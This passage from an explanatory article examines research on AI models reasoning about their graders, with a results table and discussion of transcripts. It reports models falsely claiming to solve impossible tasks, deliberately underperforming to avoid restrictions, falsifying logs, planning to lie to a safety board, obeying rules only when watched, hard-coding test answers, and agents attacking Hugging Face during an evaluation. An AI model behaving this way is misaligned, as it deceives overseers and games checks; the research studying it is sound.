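| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have solved an impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

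Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model improved on the logs because it learned to be honest or because it learned to keep its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning.

Critics object that the definition requires the model to know what the task's author is thinking. Suppose two people send a model identically worded programming tasks. One doesn't consider grading part of the scenario, while the other expects the model to consider how someone will judge its work. If the model tries to work out which kind of author it has, it is already reasoning about something outside the scenario.

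One of the published transcripts shows the difficulty. The late checkpoint was asked whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it reasoned at length about where the question came from and what its writers might have meant. The critics argue that a careful person would do the same with such an ambiguous question, and that a question about oversight naturally makes one think about oversight. They are right about this example, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't present it as a plain case of bad intent either. They say that one can't tell directly from the model's reasoning why it took misaligned actions.

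Other transcripts are harder to explain as careful reading. In one test, a model submitted private answers to a survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It inferred that the board couldn't check the copy and wrote "So we can lie". It then wondered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two. In another test, the model considered breaking a rule against using code, but decided to obey because someone might see. Obeying was right, but the model would lose this reason to obey if it thought nobody was watching.

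Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that "Metagaming does not in itself cause harm". They found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona. On the safety-board survey, metagaming became more common with no net change in the rate of misaligned actions. Counting transcripts that mention a grader is therefore a poor measure of how far a model follows one. The experiment with contrasting documents avoids this problem because it measures what a model does when its beliefs change, without relying on anyone's interpretation of its thoughts.

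The critics also point out that people use recent models for everyday programming without seeing them look for a hidden scorer. This is compatible with the experiments, because Højmark and colleagues hold that a model may seek reward in some kinds of situations and not others, and they expect this to be most pronounced in tasks that resemble its training. In samples of real use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These figures cover only metagaming that the models wrote down.

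### When guessing the grader helps

A model that thinks about its grader may just be trying to understand the task. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, without saying what to return for an empty list. The accompanying tests expect zero. A model that reads the tests and returns zero has learned something about what the programmer wants, much as a learner can infer a teacher's target from praise. If the model instead stores the expected answers for the five lists in the tests, it has used the same information to get a good score with a function that doesn't work.

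A model whose goal is to help the programmer treats the tests as evidence of what the programmer intended, so it stops deferring to a test that turns out to contain a typo. A reward-seeking model may infer the programmer's intention equally well, but it uses this information only to predict the score. If it detected the typo, it would write a function that reproduced the error.

The same difference would show at the hole in the corridor. A learner that uses inverse reward design would suspect an oversight and go around the hole. A reward-seeking learner could suspect one too and walk through anyway, because the beeper still sounds there and the learner acts on the reward rather than on its understanding of the designer.

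When the grader rewards what the designer wants, this difference has no effect on behaviour. It matters when the grader makes a mistake or is absent. Sometimes the designer does want the highest score, as in a contest. Studying the scoring rules is then part of the job, but that doesn't justify breaking other rules to learn them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

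A designer can tell the model what the grader is for and when to disregard it. This helps a model that is unsure what the designer wants. But a reward-seeking model can treat the explanation as another clue about how its behaviour will be graded, and follow it only where it expects to be graded that way. Training against bad behaviour can fail for the same reason. The model may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in situations like the ones it has seen.
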